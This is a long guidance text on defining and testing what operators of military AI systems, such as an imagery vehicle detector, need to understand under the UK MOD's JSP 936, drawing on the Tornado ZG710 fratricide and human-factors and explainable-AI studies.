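Paragraph 61 of JSP 936 calls for an analysis of how people interact with the system, and the Ministry of Defence leaves the method to the team. A good way to start is to sit beside an operator for a shift and write down every point at which they have to choose between two actions. The team then records what the system contributes to each choice, what happens if the operator chooses wrongly, and who else might notice the mistake.

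A project may already have some of this information. The discussion card *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?* reproduces the starting questions for assessing ethical risk from Part 2 of JSP 936, the unpublished guidance. They cover which human decisions the system will replace, support or inform, who will use it and under what time pressure, and how it might fail. A project that has answered them has a rough first draft of the list.

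### The analyst's decisions

For the analyst with the vehicle detector, the list might begin like this.

| Decision | What the detector contributes | If the analyst is mistaken | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the detector on this batch of images | Nothing | Nobody knows the error rates for the whole batch | Probably nobody |
| Whether to report a mark | The mark and its score | A patrol goes out to look at a barn | The patrol, within hours |
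| Whether to leave an unmarked tile unopened | The absence of a mark | A convoy drives towards a vehicle that nobody reported | The convoy, too late |
| Whether to carry on when the marks stop | Nothing | Hours of images go by without a search | The next shift, perhaps |

The detector contributes nothing to the first and last decisions, so they depend entirely on what the analyst already knows. A team that began by asking whether users understood what was on the screen would miss both decisions.

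The last column helps the team decide how demanding each requirement should be. The team should set a higher standard for decisions that lead to a missed vehicle than for those that lead to a false report. A false report wastes a patrol's morning, but the patrol corrects it, whereas nobody corrects a missed vehicle until it does some damage.

The list should also include the time available. If the analyst has 40 minutes to deal with 293 marks, each one gets about eight seconds. An analyst working at that speed can't use knowledge that takes five minutes to apply, however well they did in the classroom.

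The list also needs to change when the system's use changes, for example if the unit starts passing marks to the people who select targets. Paragraph 58 of JSP 936 requires a team to re-examine how people exercise control whenever the context of use changes, and it makes sense to redo the list at the same time.

### The Dstl guidance on roles

Another card in the same set, *How much understanding is sufficient?*, gives public guidance on who needs to know what. The cards come from a Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) project. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), Dstl invited bids for an AI ethics training tool in spring 2024, and a King's College London team working with the firm Compass Ethics won the contract.

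The card defines appropriate understanding as the minimum knowledge that each group needs to engage with a system safely and ethically. It separates four roles:

- Operators need practical knowledge of how to deploy, monitor and manage the system, including its behaviours, fail states and limits.
- Supervisors need a broader view of its performance and risk.
- Decision-makers, who may sit above the operators, need to know about capabilities, strategic risks, governance and ethical implications.
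- Developers need in-depth technical expertise, including the system's design, its vulnerabilities and where its data came from.

Because the requirement is a minimum, a team can leave things out. The analyst does not need to know the model's architecture, and studying it takes time away from learning how snow affects the detector.

But nobody could fail any of these requirements. An analyst who can recite that ice on the lens stops the marks has some practical understanding of fail states, and so does one who spots the ice at four in the morning. The card also says that people should be able to trust that they are deciding on sufficient information, but an overconfident analyst would trust this even when the information was insufficient. The entry for supervisors is only one sentence long.

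According to its disclaimer, the card is a prompt for discussion and does not replace a risk assessment. The problem arises if a team copies the card's wording into a specification.

*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a worked case from the same set, has a similar gap. In it, a commander launches a strike on the advice of a system with flawed data about civilian movements, and civilians die. The card recommends that the system point out the limits of its data and that the armed forces provide "proper training for operators", but it does not specify what the training should enable operators to do. The story suggests an answer that a team could test. When a recommendation relies on the previous day's data about civilians, the commander should ask for a newer observation before approving the strike.

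### Failures that only the operator can stop

A list of decisions covers only the choices that operators know they are making, so it leaves out errors such as overlooking ice on a lens. The team therefore needs a second list, which starts from the ways the system can fail.

Much of the material for the requirement should come from the safety argument, a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use. Paragraph 82 of JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the effects of reasonable failure modes, design protections against them where possible, and tell the risk owner about the rest. Paragraph 125 requires an analysis of how the work is divided between people and AI, partly to understand what people do to keep the system safe. These documents will contain sentences such as "the operator will detect a loss of imagery".

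Each of these sentences assumes that somebody understands something. The team can turn the assumption into a requirement by answering four questions:

1. What will the operator see or hear when this failure happens?
2. What must they already know to recognise it?
3. What must they do, and how soon?
4. What happens if they do nothing?

Ice on the lens, for example, leaves the analyst with an unmarked screen. But at the detector's false-mark rate of 2%, 10,000 tiles of empty farmland should still produce about 200 marks, so a screen with none almost certainly means a fault. Few analysts would work this out during a shift, but it takes a minute to teach. The analyst must open some of the raw images before telling anyone that the area is clear.

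Sometimes the answer to the first question is "nothing". If a software fault delivers yesterday's images under today's date, and the fields look the same on both days, even an excellent analyst will probably not notice. The sentence in the safety argument is then false. The team has to change the design, perhaps by showing when the camera took each image, because a requirement for the analyst would only hide the problem.

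### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado, ZG710, that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The missile killed the pilot and navigator. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. It classified tracks using criteria that people had programmed into its computer rather than machine learning, but its crew had to interpret a computer's label much as the analyst does.

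The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. The battery sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, in accordance with their rules of engagement.

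The symbol showed only that the track fitted a set of criteria for flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent towards the airfield. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so a crew member who took that lack as confirmation of the symbol would have counted the same evidence twice. The summary does not record whether anyone did this.

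Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training had concentrated on generic threats and included too little on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The board listed the firing doctrine and the training among the contributory factors. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

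The four questions lead to a requirement along these lines: a crew member must be able, within a minute and with only the information available to an isolated battery, to separate tracks that could be a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed from tracks that could not. The test would have to include real missiles as well as false alarms, and count mistakes in both directions. Holding fire against a real anti-radiation missile could kill the crew, and a course made up entirely of false alarms would teach them to hold fire. The doctrine would also have to change, because teaching people to doubt a symbol achieves little if they are ordered to engage early.

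Better understanding would have left most of the other causes in place.

| Contributory factor | What would remove it | What a better-informed Patriot crew could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad classification criteria | Criteria based on the known threat from Iraq | Give the symbol less weight |
| No codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used | Loading the codes | Give the silence less weight |
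| The battery's communications equipment still in transit | The equipment | Ask the neighbouring battery by radio, if there was time |
| Return routes that ignored the positions of Patriot batteries | Better planning | Expect friendly aircraft there, if someone had passed on the routes |
| A fault in the Tornado's IFF | A repair, or a warning in the cockpit | Nothing |

The Tornado's crew were also operators. Procedures existed for returning with a failed IFF, but they were useless to a crew who did not know their IFF had failed. The navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times. The most likely cause was a power failure, and investigators found that some power failures might not show in the cockpit. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every failure mode and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off, both of which would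 help a crew notice a failure.

Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. We don't know whether a better-trained Patriot crew would have held fire, but the inquiry supports the narrower point that nobody had prepared them for the kind of error the system made that night.

### Performance, conditions and standard

Defence training policy already has a form for writing such requirements. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 822 Vol 2 Individual Training* (2024) makes the Defence Systems Approach to Training compulsory for all individual training. Analysts of a role break it down into duties, tasks and sub-tasks, and record these in a Role Performance Statement. Each entry has three parts, which the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Direction and Guidance for Training and Education* (2023) defines roughly as follows:

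- The performance is what the person has to do.
- The conditions are the aspects of the environment that affect the performance, such as equipment, protective clothing or access to reference materials.
- The standard is the criterion of success.

Training objectives take the same form. An assessment specification then sets out the type of test, the marking, the pass and fail criteria, and the consequences of failing.

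The Association for Talent Development's *Mager's Model for Writing Learning Objectives* traces the three-part pattern to Robert Mager in 1962. Trainers who use the pattern tend to be strict about verbs, which is awkward for a policy whose central word is "understood". The Bureau of Land Management, a US government agency, tells its trainers to describe what an employee has to do rather than know, and to avoid the words "understand" and "know".

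The advice is still sound, because the usual alternative is worse. Most training documents probably contain something like "The analyst is aware that the detector performs poorly over snow", a requirement that everyone who has sat through the briefing meets. The analyst needs to stop using the detector's marks when snow appears, and an examiner can watch for that.

The conditions should include some cases that did not appear in the analyst's training. Otherwise, an analyst could pass by memorising "snow: ignore the marks" without understanding the reason for it. For snow alone, this might be good enough. But an analyst who understands that the measured error rates apply only to images like those the system was tested on will also stop for a flooded valley or a new camera, which no rule on the card mentions.

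Paragraph 122 of JSP 936 requires an acceptance criterion for each human-factors requirement, and JSP 822 requires a standard for each training objective. One agreed sentence in this form can serve as both. If different people write them separately, the project may accept the detector on the assumption that analysts catch nine bad batches in ten, while the school passes anyone who catches six.

JSP 822 also includes a check against training people for problems that training cannot solve. The analysis begins with a scoping exercise, which may conclude that the best solution is a new procedure or new equipment. A silent IFF failure would be a good candidate for this kind of solution.

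### Four requirements for the analyst

These requirements are complete enough to test, but the numbers are invented. A real team would need to justify each pass mark statistically and by the harm a mistake could cause.

| Requirement | Performance | Conditions | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a mark | Estimate what share of a batch's marks are right, and write a report line about one of them | Six batches of 10,000 tiles, with different expected numbers of vehicles; the detector's two error rates and a calculator to hand; two minutes for each batch | Within 10 percentage points in at least five batches; no unchecked mark called "confirmed" |
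| Conditions of poor performance | Before seeing any marks, outline the parts of an image where the detector is likely to miss vehicles or mark something else | Twenty new images of farmland in clear daylight, some with tree lines or harvesters; one minute for each image | At least 90% of the known weak areas outlined; no more than a quarter of the total image area outlined |
| Use outside operating conditions | Decide whether the detector is suitable for a batch; if not, set the marks aside and tell the supervisor why | Twenty batches, ten of them unsuitable because of snow, buildings, cloud or a different camera, with at least two problems that training did not cover; no warning on the screen; one minute for each batch | At least nine of the ten unsuitable batches stopped, with the right reason; no more than two suitable ones stopped |
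| Reverting to manual work | Notice that the detector has failed, search the most important tiles by eye, and report what remains unsearched | In the middle of a normal shift, without notice; the marks stop but the screen looks normal; a report is due in one hour | Failure noticed within ten minutes; at least 85% of the vehicles in the searched tiles found; no unsearched area reported as clear |

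The first requirement tests whether the analyst mistakes the detector's 95% for the chance that a mark is right. If 300 of the 10,000 tiles contain the vehicle, the detector marks 285 of them and 194 tiles that don't contain it, so about 60% of the marks are right. An analyst who answers 95% fails. The analyst gets a calculator because the test conditions should match the job, where one would be available.

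The second and third need a limit on caution. Without one, an analyst who outlined the whole image or rejected every batch would pass but be no use to the unit. Requiring the analyst to give the right reason also makes it harder to pass by guessing, and gives the supervisor something to act on.

The fourth requirement is partly arithmetic. At five seconds a tile, searching 10,000 tiles by eye takes almost 14 hours, but the analyst has only one hour. Working without a pause, they can search about 720 tiles, so they have to choose the roads and tree lines that matter most to the commander and say that the rest is unsearched. The 85% represents what the unit's analysts found by eye before the detector arrived. Paragraph 76 of JSP 936 requires teams to consider such existing targets when AI replaces or complements an older method.

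### The ATRACT checklist

Few development teams publish their attempts to put the principle of Understanding into practice. One exception is ATRACT, a research project on a drone system that helps medics with battlefield triage (sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment). *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, starts from the five defence principles and adds others from medical ethics. The team fills in a short form with "yes", "no", "partial" or "not applicable", and a longer one with enough detail for an audit.

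The checklist usefully names the relevant operator, the medic. It calls for medics to be trained on the system's benefits and limitations, the inputs that sustain its performance, and how to evaluate its outputs. The last item goes further than most guidance. Elsewhere, the checklist covers instructions to prevent medics from relying on the system too much or too little, a way for them to reject the system's information, and the option of repeating the triage.

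As a requirement for operators, though, it would be easy to satisfy. Much of the section on Understanding concerns traceability: recording where the data came from, how the developers trained the models, and which model produced a recommendation. These records help an investigator after something has gone wrong, but are much less help to a medic treating a casualty. The line on training can be answered "yes" once the training has taken place, whatever the medics learned. Another item is to assess, during testing, how interpretable the AI's decisions are to users. This could become a proper test, but it has no conditions or pass mark.

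Adding a performance, conditions and a standard would fix this. The ATRACT system includes a component that analyses facial expressions, so a team might ask what happens when a bandage covers the casualty's face. The performance would be for the medic to accept, repeat or override the system's triage category. The conditions would be twelve simulated casualties, with thirty seconds for each. Four would have covered faces and wrong categories. The standard might be that the medic catches at least three of the four wrong categories and overrides no more than one of the eight right ones.

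Lee and colleagues say the checklist is not final and invite comments, and the longer form has room for entries like this. The checklist is more useful as a record of the developers' work than as evidence of the medics' abilities.

### Copied requirements and shared levels

A requirement has to describe what a person does with the system. Existing documents written for developers are useful, but they describe the system itself, so they are not enough on their own. For example, Kainos, a software company that worked with Dstl on applying the principles, reports that its teams drafted data explanations, model cards and trust statements in response to the Understanding principle.

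A model card for the detector might give its "recall", the share of vehicles it finds, as 0.95. Someone could copy this into a requirement that the analyst "can state the model's recall". That requirement is easy to test, but an analyst could meet it while wrongly believing that 95% of the detector's marks are right. The team can catch such items by tracing every requirement back to a decision or a failure on its two lists, and deleting any it cannot trace.

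Another common shortcut is a single sentence for everybody, such as "all users shall have a good understanding of the detector". If the team sets the level for the analyst, it wastes the commander's time. If it sets the level for the commander, the analyst never learns about harvesters. The Dstl roles help here, as long as each one gets something to do. When snow falls on half of the area, the requirements might be:

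- The analyst sets aside the marks from the snow-covered half within a minute.
- The supervisor, given a day's reports from five analysts, finds the one who carried on using the marks, and withdraws the affected reports.
- The commander, told that nobody has searched half the area, does not plan a route through it as though it were empty.
- The developer measures the detector's error rates on the new images before anyone uses it over snow again.

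In a small unit, one person may be both analyst and supervisor, and would have to meet the requirements for both roles. The commander can meet their own requirement without having seen the detector's screen.

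## Testing what operators know and can predict

Testing the analyst's four requirements takes prepared images and a good deal of the analyst's time, and one of the tests requires something to go wrong during a real shift without warning. A team will probably look for an easier method first. It could ask analysts whether they understand the detector, set them a written test, have them explain the detector in their own words, or have them predict what it will do. Each of these methods takes more work than the one before it, and the evidence they produce improves in roughly the same order.

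### Asking operators to rate themselves

A self-rating takes about a minute. After training, the analyst reads a statement such as "I understand when the detector's marks are likely to be wrong" and rates it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). If the average is 5.8, the team may be tempted to report that its operators have an appropriate understanding.

But 5.8 measures how well the analysts think they understand the detector, and people are poor judges of how well they understand mechanisms. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of how 48 things work, including zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people claimed to understand less after writing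 their explanations than before. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found the same illusion in people using AI. Participants played private lenders, and a model estimated the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Coloured cells showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. In the online version of the study, 107 people rated their own understanding several times on a seven-point scale.

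| When they rated themselves | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about what it would predict | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 |

The participants got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right. Six of the questions had five possible answers and two had three, so random guessing would get about 1.9 right on average, only slightly fewer than the participants did. Taking the test did not lower their confidence, which fell only when they saw their marks.

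Part of the problem may be the word "understand". *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An analyst who can find every menu in the detector's software might therefore honestly choose 6.

Choosing a display by questionnaire ratings can also lead a team to pick the less helpful one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from photographs whether a plate of food was above a given level of fat. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave a recommendation and explained it with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants rated their understanding of the AI about equally for both, and 65% said they trusted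 the ingredient lists more. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the pictures and only 48% of the time with the lists.

*Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately than their ability to explain things. Self-ratings are therefore more useful for checking whether operators know how to report a fault than whether they understand how the detector works. A low rating is worth following up, since few people say they don't understand something when they do, but a high rating should not count as evidence that a requirement has been met.

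### Written questions about limits and faults

A written test samples the analyst's knowledge instead of relying on their own opinion of it. The Dstl-linked card *How much understanding is sufficient?* gives the headings for an operator's test: behaviours, fail states and operational limits. The team's lists of decisions and failures provide the questions under each heading.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper on AI that supports commanders' decisions, give an example that adapts well. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different. For the vehicle detector, a question might read:

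*The unit moves from the farmland where the detector was tested to terraced hillsides. The camera and the weather are the same. What share of the vehicles will the detector find?*

- 95%
- slightly less than 95%
- about half
- nobody knows until somebody measures it

Only the last answer is right. The second is the most revealing mistake, because an analyst who gives it understands that the new ground matters but still believes the old figure limits how bad things can get.

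A good score shows that the analyst knows the facts and can apply them on paper. The test is particularly useful for rare faults, which might not turn up in a month of practice, and for faults that leave no trace on the screen. Probasco and colleagues note that operators can sometimes, but not always, easily see an AI system's performance getting worse. When they can't, the analyst has to have learned about the problem already.

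Guessing inflates scores on true-or-false and multiple-choice tests. An analyst who knows the answers to 10 of 20 questions and guesses the rest will average 75% if the questions are true or false, which looks like a pass, and 62.5% if each question has four options. Short written answers remove most of the benefit of guessing but take longer to mark.

The question itself also gives the analyst a hint. An analyst who is asked "What might it mean if the detector has marked nothing for an hour?" learns that a blank screen is significant. On a real night shift nobody asks, and most of the difficulty is noticing that the screen is blank. Adding some questions in which nothing is wrong helps a little, because the analyst can no longer assume that every question describes a fault.

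The test paper can also be no better than its answer key. If the developers never tried the detector over snow, they cannot mark a question about how many vehicles it misses there. Probasco and colleagues want developers to test systems under different operational conditions and tell users where they perform well and badly. Until they do, "nobody has measured this" is the correct answer to some of the most important questions. If the test paper never offers that answer, analysts may come to assume that someone has always measured the system's performance.

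### Explaining the detector in one's own words

A multiple-choice paper can only catch the misunderstandings that its writer thought of. To find the others, the team can ask the analyst to explain the system and compare the explanation with an expert's. Chromik and colleagues asked their participants for 50 to 100 words, with three guiding questions. The analyst's task might be: *"A new colleague starts tomorrow. Explain how the detector decides what to mark, and why it might miss a vehicle parked on concrete."*

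Before anyone answers, a developer writes the expert account and breaks it into points, such as these:

- The detector learned from images in which people had marked the vehicles, and nobody wrote its rule.
- It looks at each tile separately and uses no other information about the area.
- It shows a mark when its score passes a threshold.
- It may depend partly on tracks in the ground, which a vehicle on concrete does not leave.

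Two people then mark each explanation independently, giving a point for each item on the list that it includes and noting every false statement that could lead to a bad decision. Where they disagree, the list probably needs clearer wording.

Suppose one analyst writes: "The detector compares each tile with a library of pictures of the vehicle and gives a percentage for how closely they match. It misses vehicles on concrete because the colours are similar." Another writes: "It learned off old pictures and no one can say exactly what it looks for. Could be the tracks. There aren't any on concrete so I'd check those myself." The first answer reads better but earns no points, and its author would take a detector score of 0.9 to mean a 90% match. The second earns two points out of four, makes no false claim and suggests a sensible check.

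The example also shows how this method can mislead. A marker in a hurry may reward fluent writing, and an analyst who leaves out the threshold may have thought it too obvious to mention. A follow-up question can settle whether the analyst knew about it, as long as the marker asks everyone the same question.

The expert account also has weaknesses. The point about tracks, for example, may be only a guess. The list should separate tested claims from suspicions. Otherwise the analyst may lose a point for doubting a claim that later proves false.

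Writing an explanation can also make people more realistic about what they know, though perhaps only when someone supervises them. Chromik and colleagues ran a second version of their study in which a moderator supervised 40 people by video. Their average self-rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote their explanations, while the small fall in the unsupervised online group was not statistically significant. The supervised group also spent longer writing, about 11 minutes compared with 7. A form that analysts fill in alone at the end of a course may well have less effect.

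The team should not ask analysts to talk through their thinking during a practice shift, because doing so could make them look more careful than they normally are. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud as they judged the plates of food. The participants' preferences were closer to those of people in a separate experiment who only had to predict what the AI would decide than to those of people who did the same task in silence. The researchers suspected that talking had made them think harder about the AI's explanations.

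### Predicting what the detector will do

In a prediction test, the operator says what the system will output, or whether it will be right, before seeing the answer. This measures understanding of the system's behaviour more directly than the other methods, because the analyst has to anticipate what the detector will do. The analyst's second requirement, to outline the parts of an image where the detector is likely to go wrong, is already a prediction test.

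Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, take two forms of the test from a 2017 review by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees an input, with an explanation, and predicts what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, and predicts what the model will do when something in the input changes. An operator also needs a form that asks whether the output will be correct. For the analyst, the items might look like this:

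| Form | What the analyst sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | A new tile with a vehicle half hidden by trees | Will the detector mark it? |
| Counterfactual | A tile the detector marked, and the same tile with the tracks painted out | Will it mark the second version? |
| Correctness | A new tile with a harvester in a field | Will the detector be right about this tile? |

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people to edit the input to change the output. Hase and Bansal asked for predictions instead because these are easier to collect in quantity. Editing inputs could still be a good exercise for a few analysts, who might be asked to change one thing in a picture so that the detector misses the vehicle.

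Nobody can answer such questions by working through the detector's calculations. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people models that researchers usually consider easy to follow, and the participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations in the model rose. The detector performs far more operations on every tile than anyone could follow, so the analyst has to predict from patterns learned in training or noticed on shift. The test should measure how well the analyst knows those patterns.

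Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output, and a team can copy much of their design. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews by whether they were positive, and another classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new cases again.

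Any improvement should therefore have come from the explanations. In several earlier studies, participants saw explanations of the same cases they had to predict, and some explanations practically contain the answer. Hase and Bansal also required participants to answer every case, so that nobody could raise their score by skipping the hard ones.

Most of the explanations made little measurable difference. Before seeing any, participants correctly predicted the review model's output 63% of the time and the income model's 71% of the time. LIME, which lists the facts that seem to have counted most in one decision, produced the clearest gain, about 11 percentage points with the income model. Another method, which showed the most similar case from the model's training data, added nearly 10 points in the counterfactual test but did not help in the forward test. Combining four kinds of explanation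 produced no clear benefit. The samples were small and the margins of error wide, so some of the other methods may have helped by amounts that the study could not detect.

Participants' ratings of the explanations also gave no indication of which ones helped them predict, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires.

Participants reached the 63% and 71% after only 16 examples and no explanations. If an analyst scores 70% after a two-day course on the detector, the course may therefore have contributed nothing to that score. The team should give a prediction test before training as well as after it.

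### Scoring the predictions

A prediction test can easily produce misleading scores. When 100 of the 10,000 tiles contain the vehicle, the detector is wrong on about 2% of all tiles, so forty tiles chosen at random would probably contain one error or none. An analyst who had learned nothing could score about 98% by answering "it will be right" every time.

The team therefore has to choose tiles that include more failures. Suppose it chooses 40 tiles, and the detector is right on 32 and wrong on 8. The analyst who always answers "right" still scores 80%.

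Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the average of two percentages, the share of the system's successes that the operator foresaw and the share of its failures that the operator foresaw:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (successes foreseen ÷ all successes + failures foreseen ÷ all failures)

Someone who always gives the same answer gets 100% for one share and 0% for the other, so they score 50% however many failures the test contains.

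| Operator | Successes foreseen, out of 32 | Failures foreseen, out of 8 | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "right" | 32 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Knows some weaknesses | 28 | 5 | 82.5% | 75% |
| Suspects almost everything | 20 | 7 | 67.5% | 75% |

The operator who knows some of the detector's weaknesses scores only slightly higher on ordinary accuracy than the one who knows none. On balanced accuracy, the first operator scores 75%, the average of 87.5% (28 out of 32) and 62.5% (5 out of 8), which is 25 points higher than the second.

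The suspicious operator has the same balanced accuracy but foresees nearly all the failures and would spend a lot of time checking good marks. Whether that is better depends on how serious a failure is, which balanced accuracy doesn't reflect, so the team should always report the two shares as well as their average. The number of failures in the test also matters more than the number of tiles, because with only eight failures, one lucky guess about a failure raises the balanced score by more than six points.

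People tend to expect an AI system to behave better than it does. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants used the instructions they had given a chatbot to predict how it would behave. They overestimated how strongly it would show the traits they wanted, such as empathy, and underestimated the traits they didn't want.

Seeing a system fail at something easy may instead make operators expect too many failures. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at something easy than after it failed at something hard. An analyst who once saw the detector wrongly mark an obvious barn might predict failure near every farm building. The test should therefore include farmyards where the detector gets it right, to show whether an analyst predicts failure too often.

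Forward simulation has a similar problem. An analyst who can see what is in a tile can predict that the detector will mark every vehicle and nothing else, and on ordinary tiles this will nearly always be correct. It shows only that the analyst can recognise a vehicle. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by using equal numbers of four kinds of case. For the detector, these would be ten vehicles it marks, ten it misses, ten tiles without vehicles that it wrongly marks and ten that it correctly leaves unmarked. An analyst who assumes that the detector is always right would score 20 out of 40. For the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal gave each change an even chance of leaving the output the same, so participants could not do well just by repeating the original answer.

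The team must tell analysts that it chose the cases this way. Otherwise the analysts may conclude from the test that the detector is wrong half the time, and still believe this when they return to work.

Testers should not expect a perfect score. Probasco and colleagues point out that a person who knows a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Similarly, an analyst may know that the detector misses about one in five vehicles beside trees, but not which ones. It is fairer to ask about groups of tiles, for example, "If there are 50 vehicles beside trees, about how many will the detector miss?" An answer near ten shows that the analyst knows the miss rate.

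### Predicting a language model

For the language model that drafts lines for the commander, the analyst has to predict text. The team can make this manageable by asking about one feature of the text that matters. For example, the team might show the analyst a draft that calls the vehicle "probable", along with the reports that went into it. The team then removes the previous shift's remark that the depot is "definitely active" from the model's input and asks whether the new draft will still say "probable". As in the test with hints, the team has to run the model several times on each version and use what it usually writes as the answer key.

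Recent studies have mostly tested whether a model's own explanations make such predictions easier. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. For example, if the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the altered one might replace the car with a sports car. Participants then did the same with the model's explanation in front of them. Their instructions were to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. Explanations improved their predictions, but the size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the questions.

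How much explanations help also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's summaries of news articles, but left a lot of room for improvement when the model made medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two ordinary models did not help five other language models predict what the two would do. After further training, the two models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

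These results don't settle whether an analyst would predict the drafting model better with its explanations on the screen. Hong and Roth's human participants saw explanations from GPT-4, now an old model, and answering a quiz is very different from combining intelligence reports. The team would have to test this itself, with and without the explanations.

Having another language model play the analyst would be cheaper but would reveal little about a particular group of analysts, because results can vary a lot with the choice of predictor. When Hong and Roth used models as predictors alongside people, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. Paragraph 122 of JSP 936 also requires teams to involve users in testing.

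### Good predictions and missed mistakes

An operator can be good at predicting a system and still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people, most of whom had the help of a model, to estimate the prices of flats in New York. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some people could see its formula. The two versions gave the same predictions in nearly every case, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

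For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the two-fact model's formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

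The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so it priced the flat far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. They suspected that the formula had given people too much to look at. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when the screen showed a note that the flat was unusual.

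Predicting an output takes different knowledge from judging it. Someone who knows that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom can work out the price it will predict for the strange flat, but needs to know something about flats to see that the price is absurd. Similarly, an analyst may correctly predict that the detector will mark a tile because it contains tracks, and then report the mark without judging whether it is right. The team should therefore ask "Will the detector mark this?" and then "Will it be right?"

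Even the second question helps the analyst somewhat, because it makes them consider the detector. In a separate experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who only had to predict the AI's decisions about the plates of food were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. The prediction test therefore did not reveal the 15-point difference that appeared when other people used the AI's advice to make their own judgements. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a prediction task forces people to study the AI, whereas people making their own decisions can choose how much attention to give it. These were online volunteers judging food for a few minutes, but an analyst with eight seconds for each mark has at least as much reason to pay the detector little attention. The only way to find out what the analyst does under those conditions is to show them a wrong mark during their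 normal work.

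## Testing what operators do when the system is wrong

An analyst can answer the written question about harvesters correctly and still report a harvester as a military vehicle at three in the morning. On shift, they have about eight seconds for each mark, no question to prompt them, and a commander waiting for the report. Knowing about a weakness only helps if the analyst remembers it while judging the mark and acts on it.

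### Accepting a false output

Alex Blanchard argued to the Ministry of Defence's ethics panel that a false output does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. This is why a team has to test what operators do as well as what they know. The argument comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), which compares the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, but the user of a decision support system can prevent the harm by challenging, correcting or disregarding the output.

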